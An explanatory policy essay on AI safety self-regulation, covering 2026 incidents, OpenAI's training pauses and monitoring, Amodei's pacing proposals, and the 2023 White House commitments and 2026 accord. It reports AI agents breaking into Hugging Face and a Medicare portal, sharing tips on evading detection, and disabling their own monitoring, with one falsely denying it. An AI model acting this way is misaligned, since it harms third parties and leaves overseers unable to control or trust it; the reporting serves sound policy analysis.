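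The nuclear industry's insurance would be difficult for AI companies to copy for a different reason. The nuclear insurer covers damage to the companies' own plants, so a badly run reactor could be very expensive for it. Misuse of an AI model mostly harms people outside the company that made it, so an insurer would have a reason to inspect the company's safeguards only if the company were legally liable for that harm.

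AI companies also have more to hide from each other. The official in charge of offshore drilling warned the oil-spill commission that companies might not want competitors to inspect their technology, and AI companies guard their methods at least as closely. Anthropic redacted evidence even from the assessment by METR, which is not a competitor.

INPO's inspectors could spend five or six weeks at a plant and return two years later because it would still be running much the same reactor. Anthropic, by contrast, began selling Fable 5 two months after announcing Mythos Preview. An AI institute would need staff inside the companies more or less permanently, because on INPO's timetable it would miss several generations of models between visits. It would also need China's developers to join, because attackers can download a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro regardless of what American companies agree among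 themselves.

The nuclear programme now faces some of the same difficulties. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the NRC's chair calls INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer federal inspections. Dozens of newcomers, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor, and some are reluctant to join INPO. Of nine companies in a federal programme to test advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, said it was too early to commit because it did not yet know how closely the NRC would supervise small reactors.

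## The 2026 agent incidents and the call to slow down

The nuclear industry began policing itself after one accident frightened every company in it. AI companies had a milder scare in 2026. OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running code and using websites, repeatedly entered computer systems that nobody had asked them to enter.

Most of the known incidents happened in May and June, but the public learned about them gradually. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

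In July OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped from a hacking test, for which it had reduced their safeguards, and broken into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face, and they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Researchers later found an earlier episode that OpenAI had kept quiet about. As Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to share tips on evading restrictions and detection.

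Fortune reported in "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents" (October 2026) that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Four days later the company described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring" (October 2026) that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

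### OpenAI stops, twice

Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI halted research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the break-in and early evidence that a new model, Astra, was likely to reach "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework.

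Until then, OpenAI had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. Its new system continuously inspects a model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

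OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing needed to run it, so a job that uses 1,000 chips would need roughly 200 more. The company also said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", an unusually plain admission from a company that safety has slowed it down.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*. The company's framework said that at this level it would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards, which Fortune (2026) described as a voluntary commitment. OpenAI evidently decided that its safeguards were adequate. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September customers were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

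The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. OpenAI stopped because a research model had gained limited internet access, about a month after the company announced new controls to prevent this. It also held back an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

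In November OpenAI described a stricter system in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central control can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported that a job also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

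OpenAI now reviews a model before staff can use it and again before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about how risky a system is. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation and nuclear power.

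The pauses are good evidence that a company can stop itself even when that hurts its business. OpenAI even delayed its stock market listing while it worked on safety. But it stopped only after its agents had entered other people's systems, and its first round of fixes did not prevent the next escape. Disconnecting a computer from the internet is an old precaution, and it would probably have prevented some of the harm if OpenAI had done it earlier. The company decided for itself when it was safe to resume training, and neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government had any say.

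### Employees ask for brakes

The call to slow down had begun before the pauses. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The letter later had more than 1,300 signatories, including Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI's Superalignment team two years earlier and now worked at Anthropic.

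The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) expressed concern about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. It warned that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down, in case they were needed, but it did not call for an immediate slowdown.

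People disagree about how much automated research would speed up AI progress. Fist and Khan agree in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI is moving quickly towards automating its own research, but they think it is less clear how much this will accelerate capabilities. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

The argument became much more public in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported him. Nolan reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety lead there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a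 decade above 10%. That is a personal judgment, but an unusual one from someone still in that role.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His reasons were that AI development had sped up sharply since the summer because AI was helping to build its own successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in showed what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

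Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone significantly or carry out a cyberattack, so studying their misbehaviour would have taught people little about dangerous misbehaviour. Today's models do misbehave in instructive ways. He believed that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk.

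His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with the easiest.

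Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The idea comes partly from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside banks alongside staff. Embedded evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They could examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. That would have been useful at OpenAI, where the trouble occurred during research and testing.

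Anthropic promised that evaluators could publish without its editorial control, though it later redacted much of the evidence behind METR's assessment of its research. Evaluators can expose a broken promise but cannot force a company to keep it, so they are an external constraint only if someone with power acts on their reports, as a regulator does for a bank supervisor.

Sam Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would adopt them too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds frontier models, responded favourably. Days earlier, according to Siddiqui, Altman had told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though agreement could be difficult.

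### Why they want the government involved

Competing companies may not slow down even if their heads all want to. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives invented figures for each company's expected profit, in billions of dollars, after subtracting its own share of the damage from accidents.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 2, B gets 14 |
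| **A races** | A gets 14, B gets 2 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If B slows down, A gets 14 by racing and 10 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 5 by racing and 2 by slowing down. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 5, although each would have got 10 if both had slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to slow down does not solve it, because each company gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

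Now suppose the government imposes a $5 billion fine on any company that races. Racing then brings A $9 billion instead of $14 billion if B slows down, and nothing instead of $5 billion if B races. Slowing down is now better in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both slow down and neither pays the fine. Each ends up with $10 billion, instead of the $5 billion it would get if both raced without the fine.

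The fine works only if the government can catch a company that races. With a 50% chance of detection, a $5 billion fine costs a racing company $2.5 billion on average. Racing against a slower competitor would still bring in $11.5 billion, more than the $10 billion the company would earn by also slowing down. To deter racing, the fine would have to exceed $8 billion. Raising the chance of detection to 100% would halve the fine needed in this example. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any agreement.

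Even a company that cares only about safety may race if it expects a less careful company to win otherwise. Anthropic used this reasoning to defend dropping its promise to pause. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the employees' letter, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

Companies that compete for years can sometimes cooperate without a law, since each can punish the other's cheating by racing the next time. But they would need to see the cheating, and training happens in private. If AI can soon improve itself, a company that cheats once might also gain a lead that its competitor never closes, so the competitor could not punish it later.

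Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors who agree to delay better products may be breaking laws written to stop cartels. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. He is right about a company's own precautions, such as monitoring, but those do not determine how fast its rivals move.

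OpenAI's October policy document, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, calls for both collective action by the companies and government intervention to change their incentives. By then, two of the leading companies had accepted that voluntary restraint would not be enough.

### China, Trump and the charge of self-interest

A U.S. law can change the payoffs for A and B but not for a company in China. This is the most important objection to slowing down, and Anthropic takes it seriously. In an essay on China and the United States in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and can, because they have a large advantage in computing power.

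Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A six-week delay would use up about a tenth to a quarter of that lead. The extra year or two he hopes to gain for alignment research could use up all of it unless China also slows down. Chinese companies would probably slow down somewhat because some of them learn from American models, but nobody knows by how much.

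Amodei proposes continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips to China while negotiating with its government. He considers a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the easiest agreement to reach. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a limit on self-improving AI harder still. He compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because satellites could count missile silos but no comparable method exists for counting training runs. As a first step, the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

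President Trump pushed back against the proposals, and ABC News reported that his administration did not want to lose its edge over China. Parekh says Washington reacted by calling the whole thing a hoax. Jensen Huang also disagreed, though he runs Nvidia, which sells the chips for all this training. Less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, the White House signed an accord with AI companies that includes some similar measures, all voluntary.

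Other critics suspect that companies such as Anthropic want rules that would protect them from competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, an investor who was then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. It had just finished its second profitable quarter in a row and was preparing to go public. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse but did not think the industry should be allowed to police itself. Sacks and Karpf both distrusted the company, but Sacks blamed it for too much regulation, while Karpf wanted outsiders to have more control over it.

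Whether a rule protects the leader depends on its design. A compulsory wait before using a new frontier model for research mainly hurts the company with the best model and gives the others time to catch up. But if the law also required a company to show large safety gains before training a more capable model, a challenger might have to match the leader's safety spending before it could match the leader's products. Most start-ups are far enough from the frontier to be exempt either way.

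### Three versions of a federal law

In June, before OpenAI had disclosed the break-in, Amodei proposed regulating frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four serious risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. The government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk, with protections against political favouritism.

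On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates complained that the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress, as The Next Web reported in "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (October 2026).

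They had a point about the court test. Even with access to internal material, METR's reviewers relied on their best guess about the risk from Anthropic's models. A government lawyer would have to prove both that a model was dangerous and that catastrophe was close, and none of OpenAI's incidents would clearly have met that standard. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

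In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter bill. It would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development altogether, as Reason reported in "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI" (November 2026). Amodei rejects a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks people can build it safely.

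On 24 November Axios reported in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and the unreleased models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

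Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic said this would not make a model safe. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face that summer were taking part in an internal test, which supports that view. A law that lets the government block releases does not restrict models that a company only intends to use internally.

Six days later Amodei published a second essay with an outline for legislation that covers this gap. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists its five principles, and Parekh explains what each would require:

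- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents;
- compulsory tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with a power to block internal training as well as releases;
- embedded evaluators in every frontier company;
- a waiting period before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one;
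- capability thresholds beyond which a company cannot train or deploy a model without matching progress in safety and security.

This version brings back licensed testers and gives the government broader powers than in June. Amodei now also wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. However, the outline is not a bill, and the October draft shows how much can change when a company's principles become legal text.

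### Fourteen days instead of sixty

Anthropic has started to follow some of these principles voluntarily. It delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, mostly to better protect its models' weights and improve the models' alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, so the company slowed down before harm occurred. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work, and it has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It used its models for much of the search, which is a good example of capabilities helping safety.

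The delay does not seem to have worried investors. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the day of the announcement, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, but slowing down alone for a few weeks may hurt a company less than the payoff table assumes. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

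Anthropic's new waiting period is more revealing. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research can continue. This leaves a large loophole because the two kinds of research are hard to separate, as InstructGPT showed.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long. He calls Anthropic's wait an experiment and may lengthen it, so competition may not explain the whole difference. But a company that waits longer on its own gives its rivals that extra time, while a law would make them wait too.

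## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

If all the leading companies promise to take the same precaution at the same time, and all keep the promise, none falls behind the others by taking it. The White House has twice asked for such promises. Joe Biden's administration obtained eight promises in 2023, and Donald Trump signed an accord with six companies in September 2026. Both sets of commitments are public and voluntary, and no one can legally enforce them. Researchers have checked how well companies kept the 2023 promises, which gives some idea of what to expect from the accord.

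### Eight promises in 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators:

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Indicators |
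|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outsiders attack models to find dangers, such as help with weapons or hacking | 3 |
| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about dangers and attempts to defeat safeguards | 4 |
| Model weights | Protect unreleased weights from thieves and disloyal employees | 3 |
| Outside reports | Reward people who find and report flaws | 2 |
| Provenance | Develop watermarks and other ways to identify sound and images made by AI | 4 |
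| Public reporting | Publish models' capabilities, limits, suitable uses and safety test results | 7 |
| Risks to society | Do safety research, protect privacy and children, and empower safety teams | 4 |
| Benefits to society | Use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change, and help people learn about it | 3 |

The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but the promises stayed in place.

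The 2023 pledges covered fewer models than they seemed to. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a company that never caught up with GPT-4 and its rivals would have had no obligations under it. In September the White House changed the threshold, so that the pledges applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. A company could then release a cheaper, slightly weaker model without testing it and without breaking the pledge.

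Much of the wording was also vague. For instance, companies would "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", without specifying how many people or how much authority that would take. OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team was more specific because it included a figure.

Tom Wheeler (2023) wrote in *Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was responsible for enforcing the commitments. The FTC can sue companies for deceiving customers, so breaking a public promise may have legal consequences even if the promise is not law. But the FTC would have to show that a company had broken its promise, and Wang and colleagues found that nobody had set up a way to monitor what the companies did.

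### How the companies scored

The researchers searched documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got one point on an indicator if they showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. Scoring all 16 companies took 480 decisions.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators). Apple scored lowest at 13% (four indicators), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each scored at least 60% and all belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Membership probably earned them some of those points, because the indicators on information sharing include having a forum for it. They are also large or specialised AI developers with more to publish than most of the others, so their scores are not evidence that joining the Forum made them more careful.

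The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged about 54%. Weak protection matters because stolen weights, like published ones, can be run without the company's filters or monitoring. Only three of the 30 indicators concern weights, so a company could leave its weights unprotected and still score 90% overall.

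Some of the zeros are a little unfair, because several of the companies mostly use other people's models, and Meta and Stability AI publish the weights of many of their own. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments fit each company's role. But a company that publishes weights still needs to protect a model while deciding whether to release it.

### Silence counts as failure

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and the company may still have acted. Public reporting was the only commitment that required companies to publish what they had done. A company that fulfils 24 of the 30 indicators but documents only 15 would get the same 50% score as one that fulfils 15 and documents them all.

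The scores can also be too high. The researchers used only companies' own disclosures, not leaks, news reports or outside analysis, so Fortune's report that OpenAI had left its Superalignment team short of chips could not have lowered the company's score for advancing safety research. Because each indicator is yes or no, a company gets the same point for a week of red-teaming as for six months.

Wang and colleagues give several reasons for counting silence as failure. The companies made these promises publicly and say they support transparency. Scoring them on what they disclose is also fair, because each company can raise its score by publishing more. The researchers accept that a company may have good reasons not to reveal how it detects disloyal employees, since the details could help a thief. But they think most companies could disclose more without harming their profits, reputation or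 security.

This is a sensible way to judge a public promise, because people have little reason to trust a promise that nobody can check, but it gives a poor estimate of how safe the companies are.

The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. OpenAI, for example, had outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would do such testing. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did about it and especially what they would not have done otherwise.

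### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI had also signed the 2023 pledges, but the sixth company, Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX), had not.

"Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, but the administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The accord therefore concerns the frontier models companies are already building. On the same day, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

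It fits on one page, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not break into other systems.
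2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

The passage about breaking into other systems followed incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

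The board committee is probably the most useful part of the design. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives can't keep a warning to themselves as easily if the staff who find a problem report to independent directors. The directors would still have to be willing to overrule the executives.

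The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports, compared it to a constitution. Courts normally enforce a constitution, but under the accord no public authority receives the companies' reports or can punish them, as Görgen (2026) complains in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*. The accord leaves open whether the measures could later become laws or regulations. Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, but did not say who would be on it.

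### Dates, but none for finishing an audit

At first the accord had no deadlines. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on some deadlines.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

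These dates allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit. If it adopts the standards at the last moment, its directors may be reviewing compliance with rules that are only days old. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

### How the accord compares with the 2023 commitments

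| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 6 |
| Precision | Many separate actions, few with a clear test of completion | Names the bodies each company needs, but not how strict its controls must be |
| Verification | Some public reporting, no monitoring | Outside auditors who report to the company's board |
| Deadlines | None for completion | None at first, then five in December and January |
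| Consequences | FTC could act against deception | None stated |

Outside auditors are an improvement because they can examine confidential evidence, such as how a company watches for disloyal employees, without publishing details that would help a thief. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether a company that published nothing about protecting its weights had protected them, but an auditor with enough access could.

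The public then has to rely on the auditor, and the company chooses the auditor. Suppose five firms are qualified to audit a company whose controls are borderline, and each would independently pass it with a probability of 30%. If a regulator assigned one of them at random, the company would have a 30% chance of passing. If the company could sound out all five and hire the most lenient, its chance would be

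$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%.$$

This can happen even if all five firms are honest. A government could reduce the problem by assigning or licensing auditors, as Amodei has proposed for model testing.

In other respects the accord is narrower than the 2023 commitments. Public reporting accounted for seven of the 30 indicators in the earlier set, but none of the accord's four layers covers public reporting. Protecting model weights, the promise on which companies scored worst, is not a separate layer either, though a company could include it in its internal controls. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed in 2023, are not among the six companies.

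A company that ignores the accord might still get into legal trouble. The FTC could presumably act if a company lied to customers about having an auditor. A large developer that included its new controls in the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53 would also risk a fine if it didn't follow them, but it can avoid that risk by leaving the controls out of the framework.

### The case for working with the companies

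Vance said at a White House event that the administration preferred working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump argued that the companies had understood that they needed to police themselves. David Sacks, one of his AI advisers, said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

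Sacks had made the economic argument a few months earlier, writing that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America". The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) cited reports that he had called Trump to warn that an executive order on AI would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China.

A voluntary accord is also quicker to adopt than a law. The companies signed this one within three months of OpenAI disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, whereas the EU took three years to turn the first draft of its AI Act into law. The companies know more than officials about which controls work, and they can quickly change a standard that turns out to be useless. If the standards work, Congress can copy them. These are good reasons to start with an accord, but Congress would need to know what the auditors had found before deciding which standards to copy.

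At the White House, Jensen Huang of Nvidia gave a reason why companies might keep their word: "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." Companies do have trust to earn. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. Many communities are also resisting the data centres the companies want to build.

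But people's trust depends on how safe they *think* a company is. If an auditor finds serious problems but only the board sees the report, the company can keep the public's trust without fixing them. Huang's argument would be much more convincing if the companies had to publish the audits.

Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

### The case for enforcement

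Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets AI companies decide how much oversight they have and what it covers. A company can comply with a large team that has access to every training run or a small one that reads summaries.

In *The empty national AI policy framework*, Wheeler criticises an earlier Trump plan for focusing on outcomes without addressing who controls them. "Power does not regulate itself," he writes. He wants the rules to be written by democratic institutions that answer to the public, not by the companies that hold the power. His objection is partly one of principle, so it would apply even if the companies wrote excellent rules. Brookings, which published both articles, receives unrestricted donations from Google and Meta, two of the companies he wants to constrain.

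ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) quotes Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when companies made the 2023 commitments, as saying that "self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure." The leading companies could document most of what they had promised, so the 2023 scores do not show complete failure. However, the scores show how little outsiders can learn when companies decide what evidence to release.

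The president could pressure a company that broke its promise, and the Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 showed that this administration can disrupt an AI company's business without a new law. But that power is not tied to the accord, so a company cannot predict when the government will use it. Trump also has political reasons to avoid quarreling with some of the signatories. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump.

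Some critics of self-regulation would build on what companies have already offered. In June, before the accord, AI executives proposed to G7 leaders that companies and governments set standards together. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argued for accepting the offer if government and civil society took part and the standards were enforceable. Congress could likewise keep the accord's four layers and add published findings, approved auditors and penalties.

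Those additions should cost little for a company that intends to keep its word, since it has already agreed to pay for an auditor. The administration could reply that a company facing penalties will promise less, or write its standards so vaguely that it cannot break them. That is a real danger when each company writes its own standards, as SB 53 has shown, but it is a weaker objection to a single set of standards for all companies.

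### What to look for in 2027

In January it should be easy to see whether the companies have hired auditors, but hiring alone will be weak evidence that the accord changed anything. Anthropic had promised outside evaluators permanent access more than two weeks before it signed, so it might have hired auditors anyway. It would be better evidence if a company that had made no such promise gave an auditor similar access. The terms of access also matter, including whether the auditor can inspect training runs and publish its findings without the company's approval.

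The minimum standards, due at the end of January, should be precise enough for an outsider to recognise a violation. OpenAI's rule that frontier training must run without live internet access meets this test. A promise of "appropriate containment" would be too vague, and SaferAI found a good deal of similar language in companies' own safety frameworks.

Later in the year, the auditors should have found some serious problems. After so many agent incidents in 2026, a year of clean reports from all six would suggest that they had not looked hard enough. If a board committee delayed a profitable model because of an auditor's report, against the wishes of the company's executives, that would be strong evidence for the accord.

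The number of incidents will be harder to interpret. Suppose agents enter other people's systems 40 times in 2026 and the companies detect and report half of them, or 20. If better controls cut the true number to 30 in 2027 and better monitoring catches 90%, the companies would report 27. Reported incidents would rise by about a third even though actual incidents fell by a quarter. Tracking whether the company or the victim discovers each incident, and how long the victim waits to hear about it, would be more informative. After the Medicare breach, Australia's government waited about three months to hear about it.

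A company will probably miss a deadline or ignore an auditor's warning eventually. If the White House names the company and it then fixes the problem, the phrase "morally binding" will have had some practical force. If nothing happens, the other five companies will know that they can do the same.
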